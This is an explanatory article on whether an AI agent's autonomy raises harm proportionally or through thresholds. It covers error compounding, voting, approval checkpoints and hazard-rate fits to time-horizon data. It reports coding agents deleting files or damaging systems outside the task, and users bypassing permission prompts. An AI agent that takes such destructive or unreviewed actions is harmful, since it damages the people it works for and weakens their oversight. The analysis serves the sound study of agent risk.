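# Does giving an AI agent more autonomy raise harm linearly or through thresholds?

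## What would count as a linear rise in harm, and what as a threshold?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to do things such as run code, edit files or send messages. The model picks an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again. Each action is a step, and all the steps an agent takes on one task make up a run. Programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers, through products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

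An agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person deciding. More autonomy saves people time but leaves more room for error. Harm might rise in proportion to autonomy, or faster, or it might stay small up to some point and then jump. Whoever sets the limits needs to know which. If harm is proportional to autonomy, every restriction prevents about the same amount of harm, and the only question is what is lost by imposing it. If there is a threshold, a restriction that keeps the agent just below it prevents a great deal of harm, and restrictions elsewhere prevent little. Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because risk scales with autonomy, a claim that doesn't specify whether the rise is linear or has a threshold.

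### Run length, permissions and checkpoints

A developer who looks after an online shop notices that a discount code sometimes applies twice, and asks an agent to fix it.

The developer can let the agent run for longer. It may stop after proposing a change to one line, or go on to search the whole project, rewrite the price calculation, run the tests and fix any failures. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions analyzed in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

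The developer can also hand over more permissions, meaning access that lets the agent read, change or send something. The agent might only read the shop's code, or edit it, or run any command on the developer's laptop, or hold the password to the live database of orders. Its reach is everything it could read, change or send with the permissions it has or can obtain. (The last part is easy to forget. A laptop on which an agent may run any command quite possibly has the database password sitting in a file.)

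Finally, the developer can space out the checkpoints, where a person or a program must review the work before the agent continues. The tightest kind is an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse a single action. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who tired of clicking could either confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its tools away from anything dangerous, or turn off all the prompts. Both options spare the developer the clicking, but only the sandbox reduces what the agent can reach.

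A narrower definition comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. For them autonomy is the extent to which designers let an agent operate without its user's involvement, and access to tools belongs under a separate heading, agency. An agent that can only call a calculator, but does so all day in the background with nobody watching, has low agency and high autonomy. Their scale has five levels, which they name after the user's role:

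- **Operator (level 1):** the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- **Collaborator (level 2):** both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Consultant (level 3):** the agent leads and asks for advice and preferences.
- **Approver (level 4):** the agent turns to the user only when it hits an obstacle or needs a signature for something consequential.
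- **Observer (level 5):** the user can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

Their main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. A very able agent that must consult its user before each action still has low autonomy. Without that separation, researchers studying harm can't distinguish a model that has improved from a user who supervises it less.

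The scale sorts products reasonably well. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 30 of them and put chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Business platforms sat at 1 to 2 while a customer was designing an agent and often at 3 to 5 once the agent was running. The scale works less well as the horizontal axis of a graph, because its levels give only an order. The move from 4 to 5 need not be as large as the move from 1 to 2, so it isn't meaningful to ask whether harm plotted against the levels forms a straight line. People also struggle to place themselves on the scale. In tests for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), participants found survey answers based on the five roles difficult and slow to interpret, and the team switched to a plain five-point rating. Steps, and minutes between checkpoints,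 at least have units. Permissions can be counted, but they aren't equal, since ten permissions to read may matter less than one permission to delete.

### Failure, harm and the worst case

Expected harm is the probability of each bad outcome times its size, summed over outcomes. Suppose a run of the discount job has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking the checkout page, at a cost of $300, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of deleting the only copy of the order records, at a cost of $500,000. The broken page adds $3 to the expected harm and the deletion adds $5, so the deletion contributes more even though the developer will almost certainly never see it happen.

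Failure is different from harm. An agent can fail at the discount job and waste no more than ten minutes of anyone's time, or it can fix the discount perfectly and delete a folder in the process. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual success rates do not distinguish a harmless formatting error from a deleted file. They measure risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, following Kaplan and Garrick (1981). They keep this measure out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

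Their severity weights are too compressed, though. They are 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, so the worst violation counts for only four times as much as the mildest. The 0-to-10 scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is similarly compressed. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company 10. A real jump in losses would look like a modest slope on either scale.

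Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what a coding agent had done. In 90.5% of them, the developer lost only effort or trust. In 8.44% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, and in eleven cases (0.07%) the damage was hard to reverse. If each episode of lost effort or trust counts as one unit of harm, each easily reversed case as ten and each hard case as 1,000, the eleven make up 28% of all the harm. If each hard case counts as 10,000, they make up 80%. These weights are invented, and the counts are also uncertain because a model assigned the severity labels and matched human experts only 64% of the time. Nine of the eleven damaged the wider project or systems outside it, which hints that an agent's reach has a lot to do with how much harm it does.

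### Four curves

The discount job can produce each possible shape. In each case, the chance of a mistake is 1 in 1,000 per step, and the only thing that varies is how many steps the agent takes before anyone checks its work.

| Steps before anyone looks | Proportional | Faster, but smooth | Jump | Rise, then fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.00 | $0.90 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 20 | $2.00 | $3.80 | $2.00 | $5.00 |
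| 40 | $4.00 | $15.60 | $4.00 | $10.00 |
| 80 | $8.00 | $63.20 | $503.00 | $2.00 |

In the proportional case, each mistake costs $100 to fix, whenever it happens, so each step adds ten cents of expected harm.

The faster curve arises when a mistake spoils the work that the agent builds on it, costing $20 for every later step. A longer run contains more mistakes, and each early mistake spoils more steps, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the harm.

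The jump happens only if something in the agent's surroundings changes. Suppose the shop's server publishes the project folder once an hour, or about every fifty steps. The cost of a mistake rises from $100 to $10,000 once customers can see it, even though the agent itself is no different at step 51.

The last column depends on what the developer does. At 20 and 40 steps, the developer still steps in but can no longer follow the work, and mistaken corrections add $3 and $6 to the cost, respectively. At 80 steps, the developer doesn't step in but runs a thorough set of tests at the end, which catches three-quarters of the errors. Feng and colleagues allow for a similar effect, in which involving a user who can't follow complex material may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone.

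Doubling the number of steps helps distinguish the three curves. Every doubling doubles the harm on the proportional curve and multiplies it by about four on the smooth faster curve. On the curve with a jump, harm doubles from 10 to 20 steps and again from 20 to 40, then increases by a factor of 126 between 40 and 80, with nearly all of that increase at a single step. A threshold in this sense is a point past which a small increase in autonomy brings a disproportionately large increase in harm, so anyone who claims there is one should be able to say roughly where it is. Showing that harm gets very large is not enough, because that also happens on the smooth faster curve, which has no such point. Identifying a threshold also takes more than two measurements, because a steep smooth curve and a jump look alike with data only at 10 and 80 steps.

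The choice of measure can make a steady rise in harm look like a threshold. Suppose the shop's code has 200 automatic tests, and the agent breaks none of them in a ten-step run, one in a twenty-step run, two in a thirty-step run and so on. A benchmark that passes only flawless work would score the first run 100% and the second zero, though the second run broke only one test in 200. Feng and colleagues make a related criticism of company safety frameworks, some of which treat the ability to finish a task alone, such as earning revenue, as a threshold for higher risk. Under such a framework, an agent that earns money unaided meets the threshold but one that needs a single click of approval does not, though in practice the two carry similar risks.

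Averages do the opposite and hide thresholds that exist. Suppose each run of the discount job costs an average of $5 in wasted time, and never more than $50. The agent then gets the password to the live database, and one run in 10,000 also destroys $20,000 worth of orders. The average cost rises from $5 to $7, which looks gradual, but the worst case rises about 400-fold. A developer who first tested the new arrangement on 500 runs would have a 95% chance of seeing no orders destroyed. Average harm and worst-case harm therefore need separate curves, because we can infer little about one from a finding about the other.

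### How much autonomy people grant

Measurements of actual use come mostly from the companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked turns in Claude Code, a turn being the stretch from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly moved. The longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then slipped back somewhat. The rise was smooth across the releases of new models. Anthropic takes that as a sign that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks played a part as well as capability, which fits the view of autonomy as a choice. (A model's time horizon, the length of task in skilled-human time that it completes half the time, measures difficulty and not minutes on the clock, so the two do not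 compare.)

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets both increases as users switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction anyway.

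Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single steps, from customers who build their own agents on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, and most such emails do no harm. If irreversible steps were spread evenly, a run of 100 steps would contain nearly one on average. But Anthropic could examine these calls only in isolation, so it could not tell whether irreversible steps were spread evenly or concentrated in a few kinds of run. The data also cover only one provider, a model made the ratings, and some of the riskiest calls were probably tests. Anthropic warns that the reassuring averages can obscure deployments at the frontier.

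Later figures point to looser control. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In August the company began replacing the prompts with an automated check that blocks risky actions, by default on most of its subscription plans. Since then, an action taken without a prompt may still have been checked, so the older approval figures can't be applied to later sessions.

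At OpenAI the growth was in parallel work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median employee there had Codex working for 2.5 hours on one day in June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, which requires several agents running at once. Runtimes were much lower outside the company, but the share of individual users who had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. By OpenAI's count, more than 70% of users requested a task in May that would take such a person over an hour. Someone running several agents can take on far more unreviewed steps without lengthening any single run.

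In practice, the three lines seldom move separately. In a survey of 203 developers, Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. Developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they used no more safeguards than others. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent developers at large, and the correlations are modest. Even so, they mean that a steep rise in harm among high-autonomy users could come from longer runs, less careful review, or both, and it will be hard to tell which from field data alone.

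## How fast do errors add up when nothing corrects them?

In the simplest model of a run, every step has the same chance of error, ε, regardless of what happened at earlier steps. Nobody checks the work, and the agent never fixes its mistakes. Real agents break all of these assumptions, so the model is mainly useful as a baseline for how much harm comes from run length alone.

### A constant chance of error

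If each step independently has probability ε of an error, the expected number of errors in n steps is nε. At an error rate of 1%, a run of 100 steps contains one error on average and a run of 200 steps contains two. The probability that all n steps go right is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one error is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At 1%, that is about 10% after 10 steps, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500.

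The share of flawless runs therefore decays exponentially, but expected harm does not accelerate. If each error costs the shop a fixed $100, as on the proportional curve, every step adds $1 of expected harm. If instead the first error ruins a job worth $100, and later errors can't ruin it any further, the expected loss levels off, reaching $63 after 100 steps and $99 after 500, with the 500th step adding less than a cent. Neither curve has a threshold, because no step can add more than ε times the cost of an error.

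To find how long a run can get before the share of flawless runs falls to some level s, set (1 − ε)ⁿ equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − ε)

| Error rate per step | Steps until half of runs are flawless | Until 90% are | Until 99% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

A developer who can accept failure in half of all runs can allow almost 70 times as many steps per run as one who needs 99% of runs to be error-free.

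*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and draws an optimistic conclusion from it. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a short test, but it makes the feasible run ten times as long. The paper also tested models on looking up words in a table of numbers and keeping a running total. GPT-5, the best model tested, could handle 2,176 lookups in one go with at least 80% accuracy. If errors are independent, the formula puts its error rate at about 1 in 10,000 lookups.

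The expected number of errors is nε even if the errors are not independent, because averages still add. But dependence changes how errors are spread across runs. Suppose half of all jobs are easy and produce no errors, while the other half have an error rate of 2% per step. The average 100-step run still contains one error, but 57% of runs are flawless, compared with 37% if every step had a 1% error rate, and runs with five or more errors are about seven times as common. Clustering therefore doesn't change average harm if each error does the same harm, but it makes the bad runs worse. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), on agents that work out sales tax, notes that dependence can also lower the success rate, for instance when handoffs between steps introduce errors of their own.

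Researchers disagree about whether errors in real models add up faster or slower than the baseline predicts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one, and *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks falls faster than exponentially. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, expect a slower decline, because only about 5% to 10% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) a model writes really depend on distant context. The disagreement is partly about what to count. If most of an agent's output is routine, n should be the number of decisions that matter, which may be far smaller than the length of the log.

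### Errors that keep doing damage

So far each error has cost a fixed amount. Now let it do one unit of damage at every later step until somebody finds it, as when the agent misreads how the shop rounds prices and then builds on the mistake. An error at step 1 has n − 1 later steps to spoil, an error at step 2 has n − 2, and so on. Adding these up and multiplying by ε gives εn(n − 1)/2, or roughly εn²/2. At a 1% error rate the total is about 50 units after 100 steps and 200 after 200 steps. (A review halfway through that caught everything would halve the total.)

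This is the smooth, faster-than-linear curve from the discount job. It has no threshold because the harm added per step rises by the same small amount every time.

The growth also doesn't have to stay quadratic. If each step can be spoiled only once, total damage over n steps can never exceed n. Damage grows faster than linearly for roughly the first 1/ε steps, then close to linearly, because almost every new step is already spoiled. Extrapolating quadratic growth from short runs would therefore greatly overestimate the damage in long ones.

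### What imitation learning adds

Quadratic growth was first worked out for imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behavior. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the program's actions determine which situations it meets next. For example, recordings of a good driver mostly show the middle of the road. If a program that learned to steer from them makes one bad turn and ends up at the edge, it has few examples of that situation and is likely to err again.

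If the program errs at rate ε in the situations the expert meets, and the penalty for each step is at most 1, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. That is twice the εn²/2 above because it allows for the worst case, in which all the errors come at the very start of the run. Some tasks reach this bound. In one example from 2006, with an error rate of 1%, the expected number of mistakes nearly quadruples from 0.5 in 10 steps to 1.9 in 20. But it only about doubles from 176 in 400 steps to 376 in 800, because by then roughly half of all steps are wrong and that share can't rise much further.

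*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes DAgger, a method that lets the program make its mistakes during training. DAgger runs the partly trained program, asks the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. The extra loss then falls to about uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over right afterwards. When the expert can steer back onto the road within a few steps, u is a small constant and the loss grows in proportion to T. But if the car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. The growth rate therefore depends on whether errors are recoverable as well as on how often they happen. In the discount job, a wrong line in a file has a low u, while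 deleting the only copy of the order records has a very high one.

Later work showed that the quadratic term can disappear even if the expert never comes back to help. The result of Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, rests on four assumptions:

- The program is capable of matching the expert exactly.
- It uses the same parameters at every step.
- Training uses the logarithmic loss, the usual one for language models, which penalizes the program according to how little probability it gave to the expert's actual choice.
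- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

The chance that the program departs from the expert anywhere in a run then depends on the number of recorded runs, not on their length. Even if a single departure loses the run's entire reward, the loss grows only as fast as that reward. It therefore grows linearly with the run's length if every step has its own reward, and doesn't grow if the total reward is fixed. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recorded runs needed can still grow with the square of the run's length.

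This result is consistent with the 2010 bound. Ross and Bagnell took the error rate per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues fixed the number of recordings, and the program learns more from a longer recording. The older bound is the relevant one for an agent whose error rate is already known.

The first assumption is also hard to meet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that when a model can't match its target exactly, however well it is trained, training it one token at a time can multiply the smallest achievable error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. For a simple family of models that choose between two tokens, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, reduced the factor to the square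 root of the length. At 10,000 tokens, that is a factor on the order of 100 instead of 10,000. They also proved, under a standard conjecture about hard computational problems, that no efficient method whose output stays within the family can do better in every case. Both results measure how far the model's distribution of whole sequences is from the target. This distance has a fixed maximum, so the results don't translate directly into dollars of harm.

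Errors can grow faster when a machine chooses a continuous quantity, such as an angle or a force. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that an imitator's error in use can be exponentially larger, as a function of run length, than its error on the training data. This can happen even when the expert and the imitator are both smooth and predictable and the system settles down by itself after a disturbance. Committing to several actions at a time can prevent it, as can some ways of choosing partly at random, or training on recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can prevent it in the worst case.

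That matters a lot for robots but much less for an agent that writes code, because the agent picks from a finite set of tokens, where errors compound at most polynomially. All of these results are worst-case bounds, and errors may grow much more slowly in ordinary use.

### When the agent finds some of its own errors

Suppose that at each step the agent has a probability r of finding and fixing each existing error, perhaps because a test fails or it rereads the file. On average, each step adds ε new errors and removes a fraction r of the existing ones. The average number of errors grows until additions and removals balance, at ε/r. With an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of fixing each error per step, the average levels off at 0.2 errors and gets most of the way there within about 40 steps.

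If every standing error does one unit of damage per step, 200 steps now produce about 36 units instead of 200, and 400 steps produce about 76 instead of 800. Damage now grows nearly linearly with the number of steps instead of quadratically. Even a fairly poor ability to notice mistakes greatly reduces the damage in long runs, provided that standing errors don't generate new ones faster than the agent removes them.

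This model's weakness is that it uses a single value of r for all errors. An agent may find a syntax error within a step or two but never notice that it has misunderstood what the discount was for. Some errors also can't be repaired once found, such as an email that has already reached every customer. Suppose the overall error rate is 1% and the agent never finds one error in ten. The other nine-tenths level off at 0.18 standing errors, but the hidden ones keep accumulating at 0.001 per step and outnumber the rest after 180 steps. Damage from the hidden errors still grows with the square of the run's length. A test that covers only errors the agent can catch would miss this growth.

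### Voting on each step

Another way to reduce errors is to do each step several times and take the majority answer. With three independent answers, the majority is wrong only when at least two are wrong. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. By the run-length formula, half of runs then stay flawless for about 2,300 steps instead of 69, but each step takes three times as much computation.

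For a two-way choice, majority voting reduces errors only if each vote is right more than half the time. If each vote is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and more votes make it worse. With more than two possible answers, the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) sets out. The condition applies to each question separately, so a model that is right 95% of the time on average can still fail to meet it on a few steps.

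Voting thus creates a threshold that the earlier models lack. Suppose agents keep voting on two options until one is ten votes ahead. A step that each vote gets right 60% of the time then comes out right about 98% of the time, and a step at 40% comes out right about 2% of the time. Without voting, those two steps differ by only 20 percentage points. The threshold depends on how hard a step is, so a longer run will cross it only if the added steps are harder.

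### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model even at the time, and made a separate call for every vote. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the new position.

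For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in those cases. It completed every move without an error.

Few votes were enough because the lead needed for a flawless run grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a single vote per move has essentially no chance of completing a million moves without an error. A lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a flawless run, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. At this error rate, a run a thousand times longer needs a lead just one vote larger.

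It matters that the votes were on single moves, because Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting on the final answers to long sums. At a 1% error rate, only about 1 in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task is flawless, so there are hardly any correct answers to vote for.

This assumes that votes go wrong independently, and they mostly did. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full run, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. When the researchers also counted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than they would be if errors were independent.

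Voting removes fewer errors when the voters share a cause of error. Suppose the shop's only copy of its order records is in a folder called "old_backup", and nine copies of the agent vote on whether to delete it. They all see the same misleading name. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this as a shared failure that raises every voter's error rate at once. Suppose one job in 100 has a misleading name, and each voter errs on 90% of those jobs and 1% of the rest. A single voter is then wrong in 1.9% of jobs, and a majority of nine is still wrong in 1.0%, almost all of them jobs with misleading names. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for AI agents, gives a general limit. If each voter errs at rate e and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, no number of voters can guarantee an error rate below ρe. With e at 1% and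 ρ at 0.3, that limit is 0.3%, ten times the error rate of a majority vote among three independent voters.

Using different models for the votes may help less than expected, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

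Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested step-by-step voting on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a line. With 11 pieces on each side, which takes 143 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles. With 12 pieces on each side, which takes 168 moves, it solved 16%. If the error rate per move had stayed the same, success would have fallen only to about 72%. It fell further because the larger puzzle contained a few moves that the model got wrong more than half the time, so the votes settled on the wrong answer. These experiments show the threshold created by voting in practice, although they measure failed puzzles rather than harm.

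Their remedy is to have the model plan eight moves ahead whenever the first votes disagree, so that the consequences of a bad move have a chance to appear. That raised success to 100% with 11 pieces and 56% with 12. It can't help when the first votes all favor the same wrong move, because the system then accepts the move without planning ahead. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggle with largely different moves, which is more encouraging for voting by a mix of models than the results of Kim and colleagues. The two studies used very different tasks, and it's unclear which is closer to real agent work.

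Many jobs also can't be split up this way. The Towers of Hanoi has a known strategy, which the researchers put into every prompt, and the position of the disks contains all the information the next call needs. Each move also has one right answer, so a program can count matching votes. The discount job has none of these properties. Several different edits could fix the bug, the right one may depend on code elsewhere in the project, and somebody has to decide what the steps are. Meyerson and colleagues tried letting agents split up the multiplication of large numbers, with promising early results, but they leave open which important tasks will be hard to split. Voting also has to come before the action. In the puzzle, a wrong answer costs a fraction of a cent and changes nothing until the vote is over, but voting can't help after an agent has deleted the order records.

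## Does an agent become more likely to fail as a task goes on?

Under the independent-error model, every step has the same chance of going wrong, however late it comes. A real agent might get worse during a run as its log fills with old output and abandoned ideas, or it might get better because, once it has worked out how the shop's code calculates prices, it has less left to misunderstand. Statisticians describe this with the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far. If the hazard rate rises, each extra hour of a run is riskier than the one before, but if it falls, a developer can more safely leave the agent alone for a second hour once it has got through the first.

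Most of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and from outsiders who have reanalyzed its data.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do it as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate instead. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A typical long task is like debugging a system in which each fix exposes a new problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand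 one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them up.

In March 2025, the best model METR had tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured on the older tasks.

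METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Correcting a single mistake in the statistical modeling also lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

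None of this measures a hazard rate directly, because a time horizon is based on whether runs succeeded, not on when they went wrong. Getting a hazard rate from the curve requires assuming that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task followed by another hour of the same kind of work.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human work. A radioactive atom behaves like this, since its chance of decaying in the next minute is the same however long it has lasted. The agent's time horizon is then its half-life, h, and its success rate on a task of length t is

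S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks should therefore complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

This is the independent-error model with minutes of human work in place of steps, so the same run-length formula applies. The 80% horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about 25% as long as its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The 99% horizon should be about one-seventieth as long as the 50% horizon, or 23 minutes for an agent with a half-life of 27 hours. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

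People did not fit the pattern. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate would give them a 6% success rate at six hours and 0.4% at twelve. Their actual success rate at twelve hours was above 20%. (Ord's own prediction for twelve hours is 6%, but that comes from halving the success rate each time the length doubles instead of every 1.5 hours. With the correct figure, people beat the prediction by even more.)

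### Hazard rates that seem to fall

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change over time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the overall scale and k is the shape parameter. The accumulated hazard of a task is (t/λ)ᵏ, so doubling the task's length multiplies it by 2ᵏ. When k = 1, the accumulated hazard doubles, which corresponds to Ord's constant hazard rate. When k is above 1, the hazard rate rises over time, as it does for a car part that wears out. The rate falls when k is below 1, so the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next moment.

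Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model. It was about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. The table shows how much difference k makes when the 50% time horizon is fixed at one hour.

| Shape parameter | 6-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 2-hour tasks | 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard rate) | 93% | 50% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 (some leading models) | 84% | 50% | 35% | 9% |
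| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 41% | 22% |

A low k means a higher success rate on long tasks and a lower one on short tasks. The bottom row also agrees with METR's results for human testers, who still succeeded more than 20% of the time on tasks eight times as long as the ones they completed half the time.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in February 2026 because the refit put k significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have settled the matter, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it extends.

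Newer models improved through a change in λ, which lowers the hazard rate throughout a task, while k hardly changed. Hamilton suggests that people may be better at correcting their own errors, and warns that the estimates rest on limited data. If the hazard rate really does fall as a task goes on, the twentieth hour would add less risk of failure than the first, which would be good news for anyone who wants to let agents run for longer.

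### Two curves at 99% reliability

Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well. Each fit better for seven of the 14 models Hamilton compared. The curves nearly coincide at success rates between 20% and 80% but separate at the extremes. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is only one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on the logistic one. A ten-minute horizon on METR's curve would be 30 seconds on the Weibull curve.

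A developer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know this part of the curve. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If an agent fails 1% of tasks, for example, one broken task in every hundred would double its apparent failure rate. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% ones, but a developer can't work out from that trend whether the current figure is ten minutes or 30 seconds.

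### Easy tasks mixed with hard ones

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that METR's curve can't establish that hazard rates fall within a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and averaging over them can make a constant hazard rate look like a falling one. Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s, and Ord raised it in a footnote in 2025.

Suppose the online shop has two kinds of job. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of writing product pages, but only a 10% chance of getting through each hour of untangling the old payment code. These chances stay the same however long a job lasts, and half the jobs of any given length are of each kind.

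| Length of job | Product pages | Payment code | Average success rate | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% | 18% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 0.1% | 36.5% | 11% |

Half of all jobs fail in the first hour, 18% of the remaining jobs fail in the second, and 11% of those left fail in the third. The rate falls because nearly all the payment jobs fail in the first hour, leaving mostly product pages. The averages alone would make it look as if the agent were becoming more reliable.

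The hazard rate can rise within every kind of job while the apparent failure rate across all jobs falls. Suppose half the jobs are product pages and half are payment code. The chance of failing rises from 10% in the first hour to 15% in the second for product pages, and from 90% to 95% for payment code. The average success rate is 50% after one hour and 38.5% after two, so the apparent failure rate falls from 50% in the first hour to 23% in the second.

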